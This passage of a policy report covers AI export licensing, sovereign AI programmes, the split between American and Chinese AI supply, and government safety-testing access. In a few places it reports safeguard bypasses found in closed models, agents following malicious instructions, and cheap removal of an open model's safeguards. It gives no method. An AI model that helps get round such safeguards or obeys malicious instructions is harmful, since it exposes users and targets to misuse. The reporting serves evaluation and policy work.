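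Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs close to $40 billion. At that price, €200 billion would buy between 5 and 6 gigawatts over ten years, about the size of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. Ordinary data centres cost less per gigawatt because their hardware is cheaper, so Europe could get more capacity for the money by building more of those. The four or five planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips each, fewer in total than the 550,000 in Colossus 2, the largest cluster of the American company SpaceXAI.

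Europe would still import nearly all of those chips. The Commission can subsidise a data centre in Spain, but BIS decides whether Nvidia may supply it with chips. Nvidia currently may, because buyers in EU countries do not need a licence for chips that serve European customers. Electricity is a more immediate handicap, since European industry pays roughly twice as much for it as American industry does.

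The United Kingdom's plans are smaller and further along. The government committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations a second) within a year of the government's January 2025 action plan, mainly because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. In April 2026 the government's Sovereign AI Unit launched a £500 million programme to back British companies. A separate £1.1 billion hardware plan includes a £750 million supercomputer for 2030.

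A consortium of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, due in late 2026. RUSI describes what seems to be the same project as an attempt at Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", with help from the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK. The word "frontier" is hard to justify. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. If one H100 would take about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, as estimated earlier, the whole machine would need about a year and a half, running nothing else. The model might still serve British defence companies well, since they have documents they cannot send to a foreign server.

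### Which plans came before the June cut-off

The programmes described above were all public before Lutnick's letter of 12 June 2026.

| Programme | Public by | Stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | December 2023 | Several versions released |
| British public computing | January 2025 | 21 exaFLOPS, national model in training or preparation |
| Sarvam | 2025 | Models presented |
| A.X K1 | December 2025 | Weights released |
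| Latam-GPT | February 2026 | Announced |
| EU package | 3 June 2026 | Proposals that need approval to become law |

The Commission published the EU package nine days before the letter, and AK Europa records that the European Parliament debated the package four days after it. The Commission had already postponed the package several times, and RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* traces it to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The cut-off therefore could not have inspired the proposal, though it could have helped supporters win votes.

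The CNAS figures also support this. Governments announced 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, which together make up half the list. Only the last 18 days of those twelve months came after the letter. Some of the list's growth also comes from CNAS finding projects it had missed. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* gives 139 projects for the April edition, so CNAS added 45 by August, and at least four of those must have been older projects.

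These projects are harder to separate from fear of American controls in general. In February 2026, CNAS (2026) wrote that many countries were hedging against the chance that Washington would change the rules or restrict access, and in April, CNAS (2026) described fears of "kill switches" in American technology. The Diffusion Rule had shown in January 2025 that Washington was willing to ration chips, and the busiest half-year on the list came soon after. But by then the administration had stopped enforcing the rule, so the projects may equally reflect countries' ability to buy chips freely again.

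Dependent countries also had other reasons to build their own AI. Chatham House points to the legal risk of storing data with American cloud companies, because American courts and agencies can order those companies to hand it over. Tariff disputes had damaged trust between allies. Open-weight models had become good enough to make a small national project worth funding.

Researchers could use the index to look for an effect of licensing. The Diffusion Rule left Spain almost unrestricted and put Poland in the middle group, although both are in the EU and face similar European policies. If country quotas drove governments to build their own systems, the number of new projects should have grown faster in the 17 EU countries in the middle group than in the ten exempt ones during 2025. Brazil and Chile could provide a similar comparison after November 2026. The project counts would be small, since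 two-fifths of the countries on the list have only one project.

### What a frontier model costs

The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and faster since 2020, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. On that trend, a single run will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

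Both trends are visible if a frontier run costs an assumed $500 million in 2026.

| Year | A new frontier run | A run that matches the 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 2027 | $1.2 billion | $177 million |
| 2028 | $2.9 billion | $63 million |
| 2029 | $6.9 billion | $22 million |

Most governments could afford the last column, and many could also afford one run in the middle column. Chile's central government spends roughly $85 billion a year, so the 2027 run would take 1.4% of one year's budget. Four years of frontier runs would cost $11.5 billion. These costs include only hardware and energy for the final run, not staff, failed experiments or data centres. A 100,000-chip cluster alone costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

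*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) tries to estimate the full cost of building a frontier model through one company, which a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia would set up. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wrote it days after the shut-off of Fable 5. He suspects the company might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if things went well, but his cost estimate covers four years.

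| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million recent Nvidia chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and the electricity grid | $13 billion |
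| Access to foreign AI agents that write code | $3 billion |

The items add up to about $500 billion. Leicht says his numbers could be far off and claims only the right order of magnitude. He calls the second item "a package of bribes". At $125 billion a year, the project would cost about a quarter of Australia's annual federal spending, or about half a percent of the coalition's combined annual output. Governments have spent similar shares in emergencies, but none in the coalition has proposed spending nearly that much on AI.

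### Whether to build or to import

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that a small country should not try to train a frontier model alone. Woodward and Rogoyski would spend the money on the cheaper layers, which are domestic machines for running models, fine-tuned national models, independent testing and skilled people. They would share the cost with neighbours where possible and negotiate for the rest. Their requests to Washington include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy when access stops. They think the remaining problem for a country as well equipped as the United Kingdom is diplomatic.

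The United States Studies Centre, an Australian institute, makes a similar argument for Australia after the cut-off. It notes that France, the UAE, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models. It recommends that Australia instead invest in critical minerals, data centres and specialised datasets, and press for priority access for trusted allies. The record of those six countries shows that a few billion dollars is not enough to catch up. The case for negotiation is weaker, since Australia, one of Washington's closest allies, still waited two months for Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model from Anthropic.

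Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published four months before the cut-off, offers four options. A country can specialise in something others need, align with one superpower, share the cost with other countries or hedge by mixing suppliers. Its example of hedging is Japan, which uses American chips and clouds but pays for its own Japanese-language models. Hedging needs skilled staff and can make every supplier suspicious. The November 2026 rule has also made hedging more expensive for data centre owners, who may need a licence if they rent too much computing power to Chinese customers.

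A country that specialises can still lose control of its companies. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, a London AI company built on British skills that Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million, and recommends that governments review foreign takeovers of important AI firms. Such reviews protect a country's companies, but founders may find it harder to raise money if they cannot sell to the richest buyers. Export licensing can also draw firms abroad. For example, an Israeli chip designer could collect its chips more easily by moving its headquarters to the United States.

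In *Import Imperatives*, published before the cut-off, Leicht argues that countries should buy frontier AI under long-term agreements backed by governments. He distinguishes three risks. If a supplier raises its prices, a country needs to be able to switch to another. If a supplier cuts deliveries because computing power is scarce, the country needs contracts with several providers in several places. If the supplier's government ends access altogether, the country can only limit the harm, by running its most sensitive services on secure machines at home and keeping a less capable developer from an allied country as a fallback.

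He is wary of national champions, meaning domestic AI companies that a government supports for strategic reasons. A government that has invested a few hundred million dollars in one will be tempted to wait another year for results, and then to make its hospitals and ministries buy the company's inferior product. The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) similarly warns that sovereign AI can lead to protectionism and duplicated investment. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it.

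In the later essay, Leicht bases the argument for building on two premises, that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that no ally can rely on Washington for access to them. If both are true, a fallback that is a year behind is not enough, and a contract for access can be broken. Europe has already paid to duplicate one American system. It built the Galileo satellite navigation network, although the United States provided GPS for free, because Washington could deny the service in a crisis. But a frontier model has to be replaced every year at rising cost, while a navigation signal that is accurate enough today will still be accurate enough in ten years.

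The project would also need Washington's permission to start. Three million chips is more than the UAE could receive in five years at the planned maximum rate, and BIS could stop the sale with one letter to Nvidia. Leicht says the coalition should therefore threaten to withhold the machines and materials that American chip companies need, above all those of the Dutch company ASML. He calls this highly risky. It would use up the coalition's strongest leverage to protect a project that might fail, when the same threat might have secured access to American models directly. Leicht expects that none of this will happen and governments will return to managing their dependence.

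His argument against the middle course, a "fast follower" that stays some months behind the leading developers, is less convincing. He says that if Washington locks up the best models, a follower can no longer see what to copy, and being second does not help. If Washington keeps them on sale, countries are better off importing. Neither case matches June 2026, when Washington withdrew two models for 18 days and left the rest on sale. A European developer a year behind could have made up for much of the loss. A fast follower is poor protection against a permanent lock-out, but it is useful against short, unpredictable interruptions, the only kind foreign users of American models have experienced so far.

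## Whether AI supply is splitting into American and Chinese systems

If Washington cut off an American model, most countries' realistic fallback would be a Chinese open-weight model running on American-designed chips. That works only while buyers can combine the two countries' products. If AI supply split into an American and a Chinese system, a government would have to take everything from one side.

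### What would count as a split

A layer of the AI stack has split when choosing one side's product stops a buyer from using the other's, whether because of incompatible technology, an exclusive contract or a government rule. Competition between two suppliers does not meet this definition, however uneven their market shares.

| Layer | Evidence for a split | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Programs run on only one side's chips, or governments punish buyers for mixing them | Buyers own both kinds |
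| Data centres and cloud | Operators must turn away one side's customers | The same operator serves both |
| Models | New models run well only on their own side's chips, or governments ban the other side's models | Chinese models run on American chips |
| Applications | Products cannot change models | Developers switch freely |

The American and Chinese home markets can separate without other countries having to choose between them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) cites Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market has fallen to zero. A Brazilian company can still use both American and Chinese products.

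If a share m of AI work outside China uses Chinese models and a share c runs on Chinese chips, then at least m − c of that work runs Chinese models on non-Chinese chips. With hypothetical shares of 40% and 2%, the minimum is 38%. AI supply therefore cannot split fully into American and Chinese systems while Chinese models are popular abroad and Chinese chips are rare there.

### Huawei's chips abroad

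Huawei is the main Chinese maker of AI chips. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reports that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) sovereign AI project. Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei also wants to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and American officials were working on a counterbid.

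*Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that Malaysia had not announced a supplier for the cloud by 8 September. The project equals about half a percent of the data-centre investment Malaysia has approved since 2021, so it matters mostly as a precedent. Malaysian buyers did not yet need a licence for Nvidia chips, so the November 2026 rule cannot explain the interest in Huawei. The rule now makes Nvidia chips harder to get, but it also gives Malaysia a reason to avoid Huawei, because BIS considers a country's cooperation when it reviews licence applications. BIS has also warned that using the 910C could break US rules.

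Huawei has few chips to export. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that it could not satisfy demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei sends limited volumes to some countries with strong demand, which he did not name.

Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Each has a peak of one petaFLOPS (a million billion operations a second) on 8-bit numbers, or 8,000 TPP, so the planned output totals 6 billion TPP, as much as about 380,000 H100s. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the chips, gets far fewer working ones from each silicon wafer than Taiwan's TSMC does.

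Huawei's future chips may be closer to Nvidia's than Tom's Hardware suggests. It compares the Ascend 960DT, due in 2027 with 2 petaFLOPS, to Nvidia's H200 from 2023, which it lists at 4 petaFLOPS. Nvidia advertises that rate for calculations that can skip zeros, and the H200's ordinary rate is about 2, so on paper the Huawei chip would match it four years later. That is still well behind what Nvidia sells now, and a data centre that makes up the difference with more chips uses more electricity.

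Software is a more lasting obstacle to mixing American and Chinese chips. Programs for Nvidia chips usually rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, while Huawei's chips use Huawei's CANN. Engineers have to adapt training code to move it from one to the other, and large Chinese companies other than the developer DeepSeek still depend heavily on CUDA for training, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

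Finished models move more easily between the two systems. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model for Huawei's CANN software and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD. But it published the weights in standard formats that programs built on Nvidia's CUDA can use. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. If V5 runs badly on Nvidia chips, that would be the first serious sign of a split between the two countries' models.

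### American chips for China

Washington has meanwhile approved large sales of American chips to China. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee count reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which the Pentagon lists as having links to the Chinese military, account for 31% of the total.

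The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and the MI325X has more, so the approved chips total at least 13.9 billion TPP. That is more than twice Huawei's planned output of the 950PR for all of 2026, and over 17 times the ordinary three-year quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given Poland. Allies that would have faced such quotas could fairly question whether Washington was more worried about them than about China.

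Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had permission to buy H200s and none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped the shipments. The terms may have put buyers off, since they included a 25% fee for the US government and testing in the United States. Beijing may also have discouraged purchases, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The approvals show what Washington was prepared to allow, but give little indication of how many American chips Chinese companies have.

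### Whether the controls also limit Chinese exports

American controls give foreign buyers a reason to look for Chinese suppliers, but they also limit how much those suppliers can sell. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, produces fewer of them because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia chips buy most of the chips SMIC does make.

The November rule may tighten Huawei's supply of chips for export further. Singh reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China could be renting a quarter of its computing power abroad by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If Chinese companies lost all of it at the end of 2026, they would need a third more capacity at home to replace it, and Huawei would have even fewer chips for Malaysia or Egypt. This is one think tank's forecast, and many tenants will keep some access under the rule's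 threshold.

By the same reasoning, selling H200s to China could help Huawei's exports. If Tencent had 150,000 more Nvidia chips, it would need fewer from Huawei, which could sell the difference abroad. Huang has argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. Those sales may raise Nvidia's revenue and keep Chinese developers using CUDA, but it is less clear that they would help American suppliers compete in third countries.

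Over several years, the controls could help Huawei become an exporter of AI chips. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, from customers who might otherwise have bought Nvidia's products. That money helps pay for new factories. SMIC wants to increase its advanced production fivefold in two years. If it succeeds and Chinese demand grows more slowly than that, Huawei will have chips to export, though too late for buyers choosing equipment in 2026.

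Chinese developers may publish open weights partly to get around their shortage of chips. A developer that serves foreign customers from its own data centres needs chips for every query, but if it publishes the weights, customers have to find the chips themselves. China can therefore export models widely while exporting almost no hardware.

### Data centres and clouds

Rules against mixing American and Chinese ties have gone furthest in data centres. Under the November rule, an operator that rents Chinese companies computing power equal to more than about 750 H100s may have to choose between those customers and its next shipment of American chips. Some individual deals also include exclusive terms, such as G42's promise to unwind its ties with Huawei.

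But the rule restricts Chinese customers, not Chinese models, so a Malaysian bank can run Kimi K3 on 64 Nvidia chips in Johor. American companies host Chinese models too. The Chinese developer Z.ai sells through Amazon's cloud, and in April Alibaba announced that the cloud company Fireworks AI would host its Qwen 3.6 Plus model, according to the think tank ORF Middle East.

Europe may add its own restrictions on American suppliers. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would largely exclude American-owned providers from the most sensitive public contracts. Non-European providers could qualify for some of these contracts if Brussels recognised their home country, but it could not recognise a country whose rules "impede the provision of state-of-the-art technologies". Barczentewicz points out in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that this wording, read literally, would disqualify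 any country with export controls. In the same week, he writes, EU members agreed to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, and to buy American AI chips.

### Chinese models in use

Chinese open-weight models have spread widely. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen had the largest family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, with over 100,000 derivatives (versions that others have adapted). A derivative takes little effort to make, and thousands may have no users, so the number of derivatives measures developers' interest better than use.

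Chinese models' share of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many different models, rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in April 2026, according to ORF Middle East. The share is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and Chinese tokens are cheap. If they cost a seventh as much as the others, 45% of the tokens would be only about 10% of the spending. The figures leave out companies that run a model on their own machines, which probably understates Chinese use, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which overstates it.

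National programmes build on models from both countries. Llama is the most common known starting point, but Singapore's SEA-LION family has versions built on Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 AI Singapore released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. That was seven months before Washington cut off Fable 5, and AI Singapore had a good technical reason to choose Qwen, which Alibaba had trained on many Asian languages. SEA-LION's ability to change base models between versions is a good example of how this layer of AI supply has not split.

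### How far behind the open models are

How long buyers keep using these models depends partly on how far they trail the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the leading models on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by about seven months since 2023. The two estimates cover different models and periods.

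Estimates for individual models in 2026 are in the same range. The US government's testing body, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. Barczentewicz guessed that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was five or six months behind Fable 5, based mostly on using GLM 5.2 for programming. He notes that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in real work.

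The most detailed test concerns cyber attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through 41 recent flaws in V8, the code that runs programs in the Chrome browser | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
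| Completed network attacks | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 also scored 32% on the overall V8 benchmark, which gives credit for partial progress, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. The gap between it and the closed models is large, but the samples are small. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

The testers turned off the closed models' system safeguards to measure their full ability. A Polish bank testing its own network would get a version with the safeguards on. It could be choosing between a strong model that refuses some of the work and a weaker one that attempts it, so the practical gap for the bank is smaller than the gap in the table.

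The gap may have narrowed since. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. American developers compete with models like this one and benefit if Washington considers them dangerous, but CAISI's parent agency also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

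How much a five-month lead matters depends on what the AI is used for. It makes no difference to a tax office that summarises letters, but Barczentewicz argues that even a short lead can be decisive in cyber security. On this basis, Stanford FSI describes two possible futures. In one, a few developers pull far ahead and the American stack becomes central to the world economy. In the other, open models stay good enough for most purposes and countries can diversify. Measurements so far fit the second future for office work but are inconclusive for cyber security.

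### Pressure from Washington

Parts of the Trump administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open-source models, and Kimi K3's release revived the effort, according to a July Axios report cited in China's state-run Global Times (Zhang 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). In November officials were considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

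Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that on 20 November the Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. But as of mid-October the administration had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation of American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu was already on the Entity List, although that listing limits what suppliers can send it and does not restrict who can download its models.

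The committees mainly warn against dependence on Chinese models. American carriers bought cheap Huawei network equipment after a 2012 warning, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committees also fear that the models' low prices are temporary. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

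There is also a direct security argument for restricting Chinese models. CNAS (2026) says that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The ratio matches a September 2025 CAISI result for an older DeepSeek model, so it may not hold for newer ones. The committees add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks in the autumn. The bank breaches are a better argument for limiting what developers publish than for limiting who uses the models, since an attacker would ignore a ban.

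*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls the committees' account of the risks to user companies "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could have hidden flaws. Uren thinks the greater danger is that American developers lose the market, and he would prefer that Washington support competitive American open-weight models. Such models would also suit foreign buyers who fear losing access.

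None of these proposals would directly bind a company in Singapore. But if one became law, a Singaporean software firm that sells to American hospitals or federal contractors might have to remove Qwen from its product, and it would probably not maintain a second version for its other customers.

### Pressure from Beijing

China also punishes companies that side with the United States. In May 2025 its commerce ministry warned that companies implementing American restrictions on Huawei chips could violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. If a Singapore data centre refuses to install Huawei's Ascend chips for a Chinese customer because of the American warning, it protects its supply of Nvidia chips, but the customer could sue in China. That risk is real if the data centre has assets there.

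After the November rule, the ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Okun and Viterale note that Beijing has previously retaliated against companies from South Korea, Australia and Japan after their governments offended it.

Beijing is also building its own licensing system. In July officials discussed limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft has some features of the American controls on models:

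| | US control on weights, 2025 (never enforced) | US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above 10²⁶ training operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models above 10²⁶ operations or 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten |
| Sending weights abroad | Licence, with denial presumed | Licence | Licence, automatic in some cases |
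| Using the model over the internet | Free | Licence | Free |
| Weights already public | Free | Not applicable | Free |

Reports differ on which models China's draft AI export limits would cover. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the limits apply to large models trained on "important data", a broad Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats model size and training data as separate triggers. The draft would then cover more models, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be over the size threshold whatever its training data.

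Like BIS, the ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and stop attackers from using it against critical infrastructure. It also promises automatic licences for open-source releases and for data centres that Chinese companies run abroad, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If it keeps that promise, foreign users may notice little change. But Beijing could later stop issuing those licences, so the controls would give it a chokepoint where it now has only informal influence over its companies.

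One part of the rules already applies, and since 16 October Chinese companies have had to register before they license a listed technology abroad, sell it to a foreign owner or put it under foreign control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for imposing registration alongside rules that are still in draft, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

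The condition on foreign control would cover deals like Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. China ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April 2026. A founder who leaves China for Singapore may therefore still be subject to the Chinese government while American suppliers question whether the company is Chinese.

As with Llama, a foreign ministry would keep any Chinese model it had already downloaded, but it might not get the next one.

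### Price, openness or licensing

American companies need no licence to use American models, so their choices are the best check on whether licensing is driving buyers to Chinese ones. They still use Chinese models heavily. Uren reports that in August 60% of token requests from the United States on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The holiday rental company Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

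Price alone could explain why companies switch to Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and DeepSeek V4 cost about a seventh as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A company that spends $300,000 a year on Opus would save about $257,000 by switching to DeepSeek. If it also saw a 10% yearly chance of a cut-off that would cost it $500,000, its expected loss from staying would be $50,000 a year. The saving is about five times that, so unless the company valued Opus's better quality highly, it would switch even if it saw no risk of a cut-off.

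The timing also counts against licensing as the main cause. The Chinese share on OpenRouter had already passed 45% two months before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The Diffusion Rule came earlier, but it did not restrict online access to American models.

Licensing could still add to the drift. OpenRouter could test this by comparing the Chinese share among users in allied states with the share among American users, before and after 12 June. Kimi K3, released in July, attracted customers everywhere, but it should have affected both groups. The comparison would still miss part of the effect, because Americans also lost Fable 5 for 18 days. The largest response would probably come from buyers like the cyber agency in the switching example, which do not use OpenRouter for their work.

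Few buyers would choose a Huawei Ascend chip over a newer Nvidia chip for its performance, so a foreign government that chooses Ascend is more likely to be worried about access to chips or control of its data.

### The case for keeping both suppliers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others can remain free to choose between the United States and China without matching either. They would pool money for large training runs and data centres, keep control of their own applications, and make sure work can move between suppliers. They would keep buying American products and use cheap Chinese open-weight models where they can do so securely. Brookings would exclude Chinese suppliers from a narrower set of systems, such as power grids and hospitals, where the operator's legal jurisdiction matters more than price.

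Independence from foreign suppliers is plausible for models because the weights are portable. It is less so for chips, as Brookings concedes, citing Noetra, a Japanese government-backed project for robotics models that plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, which would give countries time but not independence.

Washington may object to a club of European and Asian allies. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, also described by Brookings, that would tell governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The department may never have sent it. The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover the allied club. Kazakhstan has joined both the Chinese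 organisation and Pax Silica, so by the summer the two were not mutually exclusive in practice.

Stanford FSI calls a shared alternative to American and Chinese AI a "third stack" and doubts that enough countries would organise one. They would have to agree on common standards and buy together, and Washington could offer individual countries better terms to stay out. A country can keep both suppliers without such a coalition, as Singapore did when it built SEA-LION on American and Chinese models and hosted data centres for both countries' companies.

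### Firms that have to choose

The argument that the choice between American and Chinese systems has already arrived also comes from Singapore. Greg Poling, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Okun and Viterale that the American message is "you can't have Chinese customers, period". He expects compliance to get harder until firms in Singapore and Malaysia have to choose. Four chip security bills were waiting for a vote in Congress. Okun and Viterale sell advice on geopolitical risk, so they benefit when companies worry, but the legal conflict they describe between American and Chinese rules is real.

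Poling's summary is stricter than the rule, which allows Chinese customers below the threshold. A Chinese carmaker that wants 1,500 H100s in Johor could rent 500 from each of three large, unrelated operators. Chinese customers would then spread across more data centres instead of leaving the region. Suppliers may still enforce something close to Poling's version, because a data centre with no Chinese customers is much easier to check.

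The pressure falls mostly on companies that own or rent out chips. A Malaysian software firm that uses Qwen for one product and an American model for another faces no comparable rule, unless it also sells to customers that the US government might bar from using Chinese models.

An operator that has to choose between its Chinese tenants and future Nvidia chips could keep the tenants, but it would need other hardware to replace its chips as they age, and Huawei currently has little to sell it.

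## How licensing affects cooperation on AI safety

Governments that buy AI from the United States or China want to know what the models can do before attackers find out. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but testing a closed American model before its release requires the developer's permission and, since June 2026, has sometimes required the US government's as well. Licensing can therefore obstruct joint safety work, but it can also help, because a government that can refuse permission can ask for better safeguards in return for granting it.

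### What the British testers lost

Among foreign testers, the UK's AI Security Institute had the most access to lose from US export restrictions. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Similar institutes in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore did not receive it, so most of the world's government testers lacked access even before Washington imposed any restrictions.

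The British record since then is mixed:

| Model | British institute's access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested it | Published results |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Tested both before release, then barred from 12 June | A minister's statement for the tests, the wording of Lutnick's letter for the bar |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Tested it before public release | Government statement |
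| Mythos 5.1, September | None at release | The institute's own letter |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September | Held back until a US review | Unnamed sources |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | Testing under way | A minister's statement |

The institute lost little testing time to the June directive because it had finished its pre-release work. In the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), four days after the directive, a minister said that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both models, but she did not say whether its staff could still use them. One peer claimed that the institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed the tests but did not address that claim. If it is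 true, British testers were among the people best placed to judge how serious Amazon's bypass was, and the letter barred them from running the model to check.

Anthropic's own foreign staff had a similar problem, because the letter barred them from using Fable 5 while the company was repairing its safeguards. After Lutnick's second letter, which Reddie quotes, they could on paper use Mythos 5 but still not Fable 5. Anthropic produced a new classifier within 18 days, so the restriction may have slowed the work but did not stop it.

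### Requests without a licence

The losses in September did not involve a licence. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only and left the British institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute later wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model when it was released.

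Reports conflict on why Anthropic denied Britain access to a new AI model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to a request from Washington. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, describes this as an unconfirmed suspicion among some British officials. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. But Anthropic said publicly that it was working with the US government to widen access, which suggests that Washington had some say.

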